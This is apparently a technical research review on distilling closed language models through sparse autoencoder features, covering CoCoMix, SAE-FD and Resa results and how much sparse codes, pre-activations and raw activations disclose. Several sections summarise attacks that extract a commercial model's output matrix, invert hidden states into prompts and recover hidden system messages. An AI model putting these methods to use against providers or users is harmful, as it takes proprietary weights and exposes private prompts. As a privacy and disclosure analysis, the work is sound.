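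Logit distillation did poorly here, improving OpenWebText perplexity by at most 0.1. Tack and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's weakness, since a student that has overtaken its teacher gains little from copying the teacher's predictions and may get worse. When they trained students on a mathematical corpus instead of OpenWebText, logit distillation fell behind next-token training partway through, while CoCoMix stayed ahead. A CoCoMix student can also ignore unhelpful features. In the 386-million-parameter student, the map that compresses the predictions gave almost no weight to 5.8% of the latents.

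Only the smallest student has fewer parameters than the teacher, so its training is the closest to ordinary distillation. Its average perplexity was 58.2 with CoCoMix and 58.5 with logit distillation, although the gap on OpenWebText was proportionally larger (24.7 against 25.2). A closed frontier model would be far stronger than its student, so its output probabilities should be a much better target than GPT-2's were for a student eleven times the size of GPT-2. The advantage of features over logits could then shrink or disappear.

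### Which parts of CoCoMix account for the gain

Tack and colleagues ran ablations on the smallest student to find out which parts of the method mattered. When they selected the four labels by activation value instead of attribution, the student needed more data to do as well. They reported that attribution improved sample efficiency by 17.5%. That is close to the 21.5% saving over next-token training, but we can't safely subtract one figure from the other because they come from students of different sizes and training runs of different lengths. Even so, much of the benefit seems to depend on which latents become labels.

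Another ablation replaced the sparse target with the teacher's raw hidden state. The student predicted all 768 numbers with a two-layer network, then compressed and inserted its prediction as before. Tack and colleagues tried three losses (absolute error, squared error and cosine distance), and each gave worse results than predicting latents. They conjecture that the raw state contains noisy components that the autoencoder leaves out.

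This is some of the most direct evidence that a sparse target can be better than a raw one, but the two targets differed in more than sparsity. The sparse labels were selected by attribution, which uses the true next token and the teacher's gradients to find the latents that matter for the prediction, while the raw target was not filtered this way. A cleaner test would compare the raw state with latents selected by activation alone, but the paper reports those two conditions in separate experiments, each against full CoCoMix.

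Predicting the latents without mixing them back in reduced perplexity only modestly. Inserting vectors without training them to represent latents had little effect, so most of the gain required both prediction and mixing. Adding only a feature loss to an ordinary transformer should therefore give just the modest gain. Adding the compressed vector to the hidden state also helped, but less than inserting it as a separate item in the sequence.

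The inserted vectors also give the model extra computation, which could help regardless of what the vectors contain. Tack and colleagues tested this by inserting pause tokens, learned vectors that carry no information about the text, after every token at the same layer as CoCoMix's vectors. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, their smallest student reached a perplexity of 25.1 with pause tokens, compared with 24.7 for CoCoMix and 25.3 for next-token training. On those figures, extra computation accounts for about a third of the improvement. CoCoMix also did better than pause tokens combined with logit distillation.

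There is some evidence that students learned the teacher's latents rather than just benefiting from an additional loss. Tack and colleagues gave the 386-million-parameter student the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the" and increased its score for latent 23843, which relates to website addresses. The student continued with "website, Ticketmaster.com". Increasing the same latent in GPT-2's autoencoder also produced a web address. Other examples are less convincing. In one, with a different prompt, increasing a latent for phones made GPT-2 write about Android devices, while the student wrote about relational databases.

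None of the ablations replaces the latents with labels that contain no knowledge from the teacher, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from distillation in the usual sense. Predicting an abstract summary of the text may help even without a teacher to supply it. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict concepts alongside tokens, without a sparse autoencoder. Their ConceptLM forms concepts by combining the hidden states of several neighbouring tokens and converting the result into entries from a learned codebook. It then predicts the next concept and uses it to guide the next few tokens.

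Liu and colleagues report that ConceptLM performed about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 baseline with 37% fewer parameters, or with 24% fewer training tokens. CoCoMix's reduction in training tokens was similar, at 21.5%. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but reductions of this size evidently don't require a teacher's features. ConceptLM's gain was much smaller, averaging 0.4 points over four benchmarks, when Liu and colleagues continued training an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9.6 billion tokens.

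### How much of this an outsider could reproduce

An outsider could not run CoCoMix with an interface that returned only active latents and their values. The attribution score requires the dense pre-activations and a backward pass through the teacher's later layers for every token. It also depends on the true next token, which both sides know when the outsider supplies the text, but only the provider can compute the gradient. The outsider would have to select latents by activation value, which performed worse in the ablation.

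A provider could still reveal the labels by accident. Attribution is a natural way to explain a model's output because it identifies the few features that influenced a particular word. A provider that displayed the most influential latents for each token would be supplying almost exactly the labels that CoCoMix uses. Limiting the list to a handful of latents would not prevent this, because the indices of four latents out of 32,768 take up only 60 bits.

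The method also uses more computation per token, which offsets the token savings. Inserting a vector after every token doubles the number of positions that the later layers process. In the 1.38-billion-parameter student, this affects 18 of the 24 layers, so the layers do (6 + 2 × 18)/24 = 1.75 times as much work per token. The next-token baseline has slightly wider layers, which brings the ratio down to around 1.7. By this rough count, matching the baseline with 21.5% fewer tokens takes about 30% more computation, excluding the computation needed to run the teacher. For the smallest student, where the insertion affects half the layers, Tack and colleagues' overhead is 17%, according to the Paper Notes summary.

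An outsider would also need more queries with CoCoMix than with next-token training, which needs no teacher, because CoCoMix needs labels for every token it trains on. At the reported rate, the outsider would have to obtain labels for about 157 billion tokens to avoid training on 43 billion tokens of ordinary text. This could make sense if the student learned something from the features that it could not learn from ordinary text, but the experiments with GPT-2 don't test that.

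If the provider also showed output probabilities, a student could train on a short list of those instead of sparse features. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) examines how many of a teacher's next-token probabilities a student needs. Storing 15 per position, about 0.01% of the vocabulary, meant the teacher didn't have to run during training and cut the time per step by 38%. Most of the experiments distil reasoning within a model family, such as from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 4B. Tack and colleagues compared their four latents with GPT-2's full output distribution, so their results don't show how a short list of features compares with an equally short list of probabilities.

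### Anchoring a model to its own features

SAE-FD protects a model's features while the model learns new tasks. The teacher is an earlier version of the same model, so the student has nothing new to learn from it. But Zhang and colleagues also compare their feature loss with a loss on raw activations, which is relevant to the choice of target.

They tested LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral, three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each one, they trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the output of the last layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This output is a vector of 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They then trained small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) to teach each model eight tasks in sequence, including classifying opinions, completing Python code and simplifying German news.

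After each task, Zhang and colleagues ran 200 of its examples through the model and stored the raw activations for every token, which took up about 0.8 gigabytes. During later tasks, they ran some of these examples through the current model, encoded both the old and the new activations with the frozen autoencoder, and penalised the difference between the two encodings. They automatically adjusted the penalty's weight so that the penalty made up about 15% of the total loss.

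Average accuracy is the mean score over all eight tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on earlier tasks since the model learned them, so a negative value means forgetting. On LLaMA-2, SAE-FD reached 52.70% average accuracy with a backward transfer of −0.46. Training on the tasks in sequence without protection against forgetting gave 34.30% and −18.50, and the best published competitor, GORP, gave 50.40% and −0.70.

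The comparison also includes a logit distillation method, Learning without Forgetting, which trains the model to match its earlier output probabilities. It averaged 41.86% accuracy on LLaMA-2 and 41.19% on Vicuna, where SAE-FD reached 53.50%. Zhang and colleagues took many baseline results from earlier papers and warn that the training settings differed. SEEKR, which combines stored examples with distillation of attention patterns, beat SAE-FD on Vicuna with 55.78%, though it caused more forgetting and retrained the whole model.

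The ablation against raw activations is more informative. Zhang and colleagues replaced the feature loss with squared error on the 4,096 raw numbers:

| Model | Loss | Average accuracy (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Raw squared error | 51.31 | −0.96 |
| Vicuna | SAE-FD | 53.50 | −0.69 |
| Mistral | Raw squared error | 56.80 | −3.33 |
| Mistral | SAE-FD | 57.13 | −1.47 |

SAE-FD is better in all four comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Its accuracy advantage on Mistral is 0.33 points, while its score on the same model in the paper's main results is 57.80%, 0.67 points higher than in the ablation. Variation between runs may therefore be larger than the effect. It is also unclear from the description of the raw baseline whether it used the self-adjusting weight. This could matter because using a fixed weight on LLaMA-2 changed SAE-FD's backward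 transfer from −0.46 to −2.38, a bigger difference than any between the feature and raw losses.

Even if the advantage is real, it isn't evidence for a compact sparse target, because SAE-FD's cosine term compares whole pre-activation vectors, which are dense. If the encoder were linear, comparing pre-activations would amount to comparing raw activations using a distance measure that gives some directions more weight than others. SAE-FD's encoder isn't quite linear, because it multiplies each pre-activation by a gate between 0 and 1, but a similar interpretation is possible. The autoencoder may help by providing a better measure of differences in raw activations, without making the target any smaller.

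One ablation tests the sparse term alone, which is the squared error on latents that were active in the stored example. With only this term, LLaMA-2 reached 52.57% average accuracy, nearly the same as with the full method, but forgetting increased from −0.46 to −0.84. With only the cosine term, accuracy was 51.29% and forgetting was −0.51. The sparse values seem to account for most of the accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues ran the raw baseline only on Vicuna and Mistral, so the sparse term and raw squared error can't be compared directly on any model.

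Training with the method takes about 1.85 times as long as unprotected sequential training. The method also needs stored raw activations, so someone distilling a closed model could not use it without changes.

### Using a dictionary without a target

*Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a way to transfer reasoning ability through a sparse autoencoder. The target model is DeepSeek's R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. In the first experiments, the source model is Tina, which is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

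The method begins by training a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and k = 32 on the source's activations at layer 12 of 28. The training text consists of questions and verified answers without any reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and insert it into the target model at the same layer, so that its reconstruction replaces the activation there. They train LoRA adapters throughout the model to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two next-token distributions:

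L = KL(ỹ ‖ y)

The target model produces ỹ with the autoencoder in place and y without it. After training, Wang and colleagues remove the autoencoder and keep the adapters.

This loss encourages the target model to produce activations that the frozen dictionary can reconstruct without changing the output. The source model can influence the result only through the autoencoder's weights. The loss doesn't use the source's sparse codes, so the target gets no information about which latents were active in the source on a given token. The loss also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, since the verified answers are part of the text.

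The scores still went up. Wang and colleagues report the average over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill before further training | 41.18 |
| R1-Distill fine-tuned on the answers alone | 39.00 |
| Tina, trained by reinforcement learning | 48.16 |
| Resa, autoencoder fine-tuned on Tina | 47.28 |
| Resa, general-purpose autoencoder | 44.99 |
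| Resa, autoencoder trained from scratch on R1-Distill | 48.06 |

Resa recovers most of Tina's advantage for about a dollar of computing time. Wang and colleagues conclude from the drop to 39.00% that fine-tuning on answers is not enough and that the autoencoder is critical. But training a reasoning model to give answers without reasoning first puts this baseline at a disadvantage.

Resa probably doesn't copy an ability from a better source. In the last row of the table, R1-Distill serves as its own source, so the autoencoder contains nothing that Tina learned, yet the score is almost the same as Tina's. Extra training of the source doesn't consistently help. With autoencoders trained from scratch, the score was 49.31% after 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the source, 45.77% after 500 and 47.20% after 3,000. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the base model already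 has the necessary reasoning features and that their method brings them out.

Noise could explain part of the improvement. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, and one question on a 30-question benchmark changes the six-benchmark average by more than half a point. Wang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run. In one run on the DeepScaleR dataset, the headline score of 48.95% came from step 2,500, but the score had fallen to 43.64% by step 3,000. That run's ten checkpoints average 44.6%, about 3.5 points above the starting model, compared with 7.8 points for the headline score.

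Wang and colleagues tried to identify the features responsible by counting latents that activate only at the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. Inserting the autoencoder at layer 18 gave the highest score (49.42%), although that layer had no such latents. Layer 19 had the most and scored 47.66%. They then fitted three clusters to the latent counts and three to the scores across layers 2 to 27, and both sets were centred near layers 5, 15 and 23. But the scores hardly vary between layers, and even a completely flat profile would give centres near layers 6, 14.5 and 23.

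The main experiments don't include a control with a random or unrelated dictionary, which would help separate the effect of the learned features from the effect of forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck. The general-purpose autoencoder comes closest to such a control, and it scored 3.8 points above the starting model without any training on the source's reasoning data.

Resa's requirements would be hard to meet for a closed model. The method doesn't need per-token codes, but the source and target must have the same architecture and size, and someone must train the autoencoder on the source's raw activations. Even if a provider published its full autoencoder, an outsider would still need a model with that architecture and size to insert it into.

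### The comparisons side by side

The table gives the main comparison for each method. CoCoMix is the only method in which a separate student learned to predict a teacher's latents.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Target | Baseline | Result against baseline | Distance from the closed-model case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | 69M | Four latents chosen by attribution | Logit distillation | Average perplexity 58.2 against 58.5 | Teacher less than twice the student's size; selection needs gradients |
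| Tack and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | 386M | Same | Logit distillation | 21.4 against 23.4 | Teacher smaller than the student; selection needs gradients |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | 1.38B | Same | Logit distillation | 18.1 against 18.5 | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier version of the student | Vicuna, 7B | Dense pre-activations and active latents | Raw squared error | Average accuracy 53.50% against 51.31% | Student only preserves old abilities; needs raw activations |
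| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier version of the student | Mistral, 7B | Same | Raw squared error | 57.13% against 56.80% | Same |
| Wang and colleagues | Tina, 1.5B | R1-Distill, 1.5B | No feature target; frozen autoencoder inserted in the student | Student before training | Average score 47.28% against 41.18% | Needs matching architectures and the source's raw activations |
| Liu and colleagues | None | 950M | Concepts from a learned codebook | GPT-2 baseline, 1.5B | Similar performance with 63% of the parameters | No distillation |

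## How much do sparse codes reveal compared with raw activations?

A sparse code can take up about a fifteenth of the space of the raw activation it encodes. It also leaves most of the activation's dimensions undetermined, even given the autoencoder's weights. But a small code can identify the text that produced it. The closest experiments, which use images, suggest that knowing only which features are active reveals nearly as much as the full code.

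### Size per token

In Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, for example, a raw activation has d = 3,584 numbers, which take 57,344 bits, or 7,168 bytes, at 16 bits each. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses an autoencoder at layer 20 of this model with m = 131,072 latents and an L0 of 114.

The simplest way to write down a sparse code is to list the index and value of each active latent. An index takes log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, so the list takes 114 × (17 + 16) = 3,762 bits, or about 470 bytes. Such a list wastes some space by recording the order of its entries, which doesn't matter. An ideal encoding would number all the possible supports and send only the number, which takes

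log₂ C(131,072, 114) ≈ 1,319 bits

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16 bits for each value, the total comes to about 393 bytes. Real codes should compress further, because some latents are far more common than others and many tend to occur together.

| Sent for one token | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The output token | 18 | 2.25 |
| The 20 most likely tokens, with log-probabilities | 680 | 85 |
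| The 32 strongest latents, with values | 1,056 | 132 |
| The support, ideally encoded | 1,319 | 165 |
| The full sparse code, ideally encoded | 3,143 | 393 |
| The full sparse code, as a plain list | 3,762 | 470 |
| The raw activation | 57,344 | 7,168 |
| All the pre-activations | 2,097,152 | 262,144 |

The first two rows assume a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma 2's. Liu proposes that providers record the list of 32 latents at every position, so that customers can check a random sample and confirm which model served them. For a billion tokens, these lists would take up 132 gigabytes, the full codes 470 gigabytes and the raw activations 7.2 terabytes.

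Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a general upper bound on the size of a code:

size ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits per value. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values, the bound is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation at the same precision. That is a saving of a factor of 3.8, against 15 for Gemma. Part of the difference comes from precision. With 7-bit values, Gemma's advantage would fall to about 9, because rounding makes the values smaller but not the indices.

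Widening the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 16 million would add only 7 bits to each index, or about 100 bytes to the whole code if L0 stayed at 114.

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that their comparison is slightly unfair, because the GPT-2 autoencoder explains 93% of the variance and the raw activation loses nothing. A provider willing to lose information could also round the raw activation. At one bit per number, Gemma's would take 448 bytes, slightly less than the plain list. Since rounding also produces a compact target, a fair test of sparse codes should include a rounded activation of the same size.

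### What a code determines about the activation

The bounds here are an original derivation from the autoencoder's equations, not a published result. Suppose an outsider has the encoder and the full code for one token. Each active value then gives an equation in h, as in the earlier six-latent example. If E_A, b_A and z_A are the parts of E, b and z that belong to the active latents, then:

E_A h = z_A − b_A

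For Gemma this gives 114 linear equations in 3,584 unknowns. If they are independent, they leave 3,470 dimensions of h free, or 3,552 if only the 32 strongest latents are listed. The equations are also slightly inexact because rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes a value by up to 0.4%.

The inactive latents add inequalities. With a JumpReLU encoder, each of the other 130,958 latents shows that

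eᵢ · h + bᵢ ≤ θᵢ

where eᵢ is its row of the encoder. Under TopK, the smallest active value takes the place of the threshold. Together, the equations and inequalities confine h to a convex region, meaning that any point between two possible activations is also possible.

In the six-latent example, this region was only a short line, but small uncertainties add up over thousands of dimensions. If h could vary by 0.5 either way along 3,470 perpendicular axes, it could be as far as 0.5 × √3,470 ≈ 29.5 from the centre of the region. Gemma's autoencoder has many more directions than axes, and the extra inequalities would cut off some of the region's corners. How much this shrinks the region depends on the dictionary.

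Although 114 equations fix only 3% of the dimensions, a decoded code usually explains most of the variance. The active latents point in the directions where h is unusually large, so those few dimensions contain a disproportionate share of its length. An outsider with only the decoder can compute the decoded approximation, ĥ, but gets no exact equation because the reconstruction error is unknown.

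Raw activations also let outsiders train their own dictionary. They could make it wider than the provider's, train it on medical or legal text, or look for features that the provider had removed from its interface. Sparse codes alone don't allow this. An outsider who also had the decoder could train a new dictionary on the approximations ĥ, but that dictionary couldn't recover anything the original had left out. The outsider would still need some raw activations to measure how much was missing.

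### Dense pre-activations

Publishing pre-activations removes nearly all of this protection. An outsider who has the encoder gets 131,072 equations for the same 3,584 unknowns, and any 3,584 independent ones determine h. A provider could withhold 97% of the pre-activations and still reveal all of h.

Rounding the pre-activations hides h less than it might seem to, because there are more equations than unknowns and the errors can average out. If the encoder's directions were evenly spread and the rounding errors independent, using all 131,072 pre-activations would make the estimate of h about six times as accurate as using 3,584 with perpendicular directions (√(131,072/3,584) ≈ 6).

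An outsider without the encoder could still learn a great deal, by an argument researchers have already used against commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) studies logits, the scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. The model computes them by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix W. The hidden state has far fewer dimensions than there are logits, so the logits for different prompts can vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has dimensions. Counting those directions reveals the model's width, and standard linear algebra then recovers W up to an unknown linear map.

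The count was within one of the true width for five of the six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the model using only 757 of its dimensions. They also applied the method to OpenAI's models through the ordinary interface, reconstructing the logits from the more limited outputs it returned. For under $20, they extracted the whole output matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

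Pre-activations have the same form as logits, with the encoder in place of W and a bias added, so the pre-activations for somewhat more than 3,584 varied tokens would reveal d, along with the encoder and every h, up to a linear map and a shift. Carlini and colleagues recovered a layer of the model they attacked, whereas the outsider here would recover a matrix from the autoencoder. The recovered version of h would still be as good for training as the original, because the linear map learned in hidden-state distillation would absorb the unknown one.

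The method fails on sparse codes because zeroing destroys the linear pattern. Each new token adds 114 equations but also 3,584 unknowns. For almost any guess at the encoder, some choice of h reproduces the 114 values exactly, so an outsider can't test the guess from those values alone, however many tokens they collect. The zeros and which latents occur together give some clues to the dictionary's geometry, but how much they reveal is an open question.

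### What codes reveal about the weights

A model's size limits how quickly any signal could reveal all its weights. Nine billion weights at 16 bits take up 18 gigabytes. Unless the weights compress well, an outsider would need at least 2.5 million tokens of raw activations, 46 million tokens of full sparse codes, or 8 billion output tokens to specify them. These are theoretical minimums, and no known method comes close to them for a model of this size. A distiller also doesn't need the exact weights to train a useful student.

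Richer signals sharply reduced the number of queries needed to copy small classifiers. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) considered a company that explains each prediction with a gradient, which shows how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query is enough. For a network with one hidden layer of n units, they prove that the number of queries grows only about as fast as n log n, regardless of input size. If each input has d numbers, learning from ordinary outputs takes roughly d times as many queries, because each output is a single number while each gradient contains d numbers.

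They also trained copies to match both the outputs and the gradients of image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, copying a small convolutional network to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. Smoothing the gradients, as many explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

The advantage of using gradients shrank as the models became more complex, from about a thousandfold for a one-layer network to a hundredfold for small networks and only tenfold for the larger image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet-18. Gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, which is discouraging for anyone distilling into a student with a different architecture. A sparse code also describes an intermediate state, not how sensitive the output is to the input. The attribution scores that CoCoMix uses are more similar to gradients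 because they are computed from them, but nobody seems to have measured how much sparse codes or attribution scores speed up copying a closed language model.

### What codes reveal about the prompt

How much prompt leakage matters depends on who wrote the text. Outsiders who submit their own text for distillation already know it, except for any system message (hidden instructions that the provider adds). The risk is greater if a provider releases codes for other people's conversations, for example as audit records.

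A sparse code has more than enough room to contain the prompt. Encoding one Gemma token takes 18 bits, while its sparse code takes up to 3,143 bits, enough for about 175 tokens. Sparsity doesn't prevent a code from revealing the text. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine an autoencoder for GPT-2 with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text. Its L0 would be 1, the sparsest possible, but the index of the active latent would identify the whole text. By their formula, this code would take about 2,006 bits, but they give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.

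In principle, raw activations contain the full prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer, except with weights that random initialization and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. They also compared 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons for each model and layer, and found no two with the same state.

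They then recovered text from the states with an algorithm that works from left to right, testing candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token in 10-token prompts for versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits.

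Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method that searches among continuous vectors before choosing a token. The method recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Common function words caused most of the failures, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

Both methods need the hidden state at every position and the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. In principle, an interface that returned raw activations for any text could replace the weights, because outsiders could use it to test their guesses.

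The proof doesn't extend to sparse codes because it requires the model to be smooth, and the zeroing step isn't. In the six-latent example, the activations (2.0, −1.5, 0.1) and (2.0, −1.5, −0.3) have the same sparse code. Two prompts whose activations differed only in this way would be indistinguishable from their sparse codes at that token. With 114 values per token, ordinary prompts probably rarely produce identical codes, although the published experiments don't test this.

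Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that recovery succeeds when each error in the observed states is less than half the distance between the two closest states that different next tokens could produce. Activations reconstructed from sparse codes probably don't meet this condition. If a dictionary missed 10% of the variance, the error would be about a third of a typical activation's distance from the average (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, some of the possible states are likely to be much closer together than that.

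Recovery might still work without the guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover errors in the worst possible direction. *Readout Representation* (2025) distorted the sixth-layer state of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and still recovered a passage about a snowboarding event almost unchanged.

Some features also identify particular words. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76% of the features studied can each be activated by a single token, and the most common tokens tend to have their own feature. A code will therefore often reveal the current token or narrow it down. Codes can also reveal broader categories. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on individual attention heads, with text that never contained class names such as "bird". Even so, the 32 latents most active for the word "bird" included 22 of the 32 most often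 active for particular birds. The overlap was 25 for reptiles, 23 for fish and 15 for mammals.

### The support alone

A provider might hope to protect users by publishing which features are active but not their values. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested this idea on image classifiers. In their setting, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. To save bandwidth, the phone sets all but the largest 5% of the activations to zero. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the original image from what the phone sends.

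The quality of each reconstruction was measured with SSIM, a standard image similarity score that is higher for closer matches. For reconstructed faces, a recognition system also had to pick the right person from 211 identities.

| Sent to the server | SSIM, ordinary images | SSIM, faces | Correct identity, first guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4 |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9 |
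| Largest 5%, positions only | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5 |
| The same values at random positions | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6 |

Removing the values from the sparse codes made almost no difference, while scrambling the positions destroyed nearly all the information. By Hoefler and colleagues' formula, the positions take 0.29 bits per activation, one fifty-sixth of the 16 bits used for the full set. Using only the positions, the system identified people about 50 times as often as chance. When tested on people whose faces were not used in training, it picked the right person 20.8% of the time.

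Reconstruction quality depended heavily on the method of attack. A method that used only the classifier's weights, without training examples, reached an SSIM of 0.059 from the positions. The trained network reached 0.173 with only 100 example images. When the teacher is a closed model, any customer who can submit text and receive codes automatically collects comparable examples, without needing the teacher's weights.

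The results may not carry over to language models. The positions of active units in an image network record where something is in the picture as well as what it is, which makes reconstruction easier. The activations also came directly from the network rather than from a learned dictionary, and 5% of them were active, compared with under 0.1% in Gemma's autoencoder. The researchers did repeat the test with a fixed number of active units in every channel, so that the positions no longer revealed which channels were most active. Reconstructions from the positions still reached 94% of the SSIM achieved with the full sparse activations.

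No one appears to have published an attempt to recover prompts from sparse autoencoder codes. Research on autoencoders and privacy has instead focused on stopping models from revealing personal data. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025), for example, trains a TopK autoencoder so that operators can intervene on the features involved. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) questions whether the field's usual measures of success can distinguish such targeted interventions from random disturbances. It also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did about as well as trained autoencoders on several tests, including classification. If that holds more widely, a code could reveal information about the text even when people can't interpret its latents.

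Ordinary model outputs already leak prompts, so sparse codes would add to that risk. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that the probabilities for a single next token are often enough to reconstruct a close match to the prompt, and sometimes the exact prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used probabilities from several generation steps in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), raising the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one case. Their method also recovered hidden system messages.

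### Leakage by exposure level

The table combines the bounds for Gemma's autoencoder with the experimental evidence. The entries about prompts are the least certain because they rely on experiments with raw activations, images or other kinds of autoencoder. The last three rows show what changes when a provider releases dense vectors, and are not exposure levels.

| What outsiders have | About one activation | About the weights | About the prompt |
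|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: labels | Which named concepts are present | Almost nothing | Topic, tone and language |
| Level 2: support | Which latents are active, but not their directions | Which latents tend to occur together | Often the current token; perhaps nearly as much as level 3 |
| Level 3: values | Also how strongly each latent is active | Little more, and not the model's width | Perhaps slightly more than level 2 |
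| Level 4: decoder | The approximation ĥ | The width d and the dictionary's directions, but none of the model's own layers | Similar to level 3, but easier to interpret |
| Level 5: encoder | 114 equations and 130,958 inequalities for 3,584 unknowns | Also the encoder's directions | Somewhat more than level 4, with no guarantee of exact recovery |
| Pre-activations without the encoder | h up to a linear map and a shift | The width d, and the encoder up to a linear map | Probably close to what h reveals |
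| Pre-activations with the encoder | h, apart from rounding | As at level 5 | The same as h |
| Raw activations | h | The width d, and the data to train a new dictionary | The exact text, given every position and a way to test guesses |

Releasing dense vectors increases disclosure more than moving up a level does. A provider could publish its whole autoencoder along with the sparse codes and still reveal less about h than by publishing only the pre-activations.

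### Leakage and usefulness for training

A signal that reveals more can be a worse training target. GPT-2's raw hidden state contains all the information in its sparse code and more, but Tack and colleagues' student models did worse when they predicted the raw state than when they predicted four well-chosen latents.

A provider could also hide information without making the target less useful by secretly renumbering its latents once. An outsider could then no longer use a published decoder to compute ĥ, but a student could still learn to predict the codes because the new numbering would stay consistent.

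Removing values can also make activations less useful to the network without making the person much harder to identify. In Hoefler and colleagues' experiments on faces, removing the values cut the classification accuracy of the server's original network from 74% to 63%, but lowered the recognition system's success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

Knowing which features are active seems to be useful for classification, even without their activation values. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested features from Gemma 2 models on safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic text. Classifiers using the features reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) above 0.8, better than classifiers using hidden states or word counts. Converting the activations to ones and zeros kept performance the same or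 improved it.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes classifiers that predict when an AI agent needs to use a tool and how risky the tool call would be. Classifiers that read the raw residual stream made better predictions than those that read sparse features. The paper still recommends the sparse version because people can see which features drove each prediction.

The classification tasks in both studies require far less information from a code than distillation would. A classifier only has to choose between a few labels, often using features combined across a whole passage. A student that has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour needs a signal at every token, including for distinctions that no classifier was trained to make.

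## Do the features of one model carry over to a different student?

The claim that features carry over between models can mean three things. The models may have similar features, so that latents in each respond to the same text. A learned map may be able to convert one model's activations into the other's. Or training a second model on the first model's features may give it the first model's abilities. Distillation requires this last kind of transfer, which similar features don't guarantee. For example, two models can both have a feature for chess openings even if only one of them plays chess well.

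CoCoMix comes closest to testing whether abilities transfer, since students of three sizes improved by learning from one small teacher's latents. Most other studies measure how similar different models' features are or learn maps between models.

### Similar features in different models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early attempt to measure how similar features are across models. It describes training sparse autoencoders on several language models, pairing latents that activate on the same tokens, and comparing how the paired latents are arranged in each model's feature space. The arrangements were similar across diverse models. But the comparison covers only latents that had a correlated partner, and it doesn't test whether either autoencoder found its model's true features.

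A stricter test is to use one dictionary for two models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied them to the chat models fine-tuned from those base models. Switching from web text to conversations increased the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The base model's dictionary therefore still described the chat model's activations fairly well.

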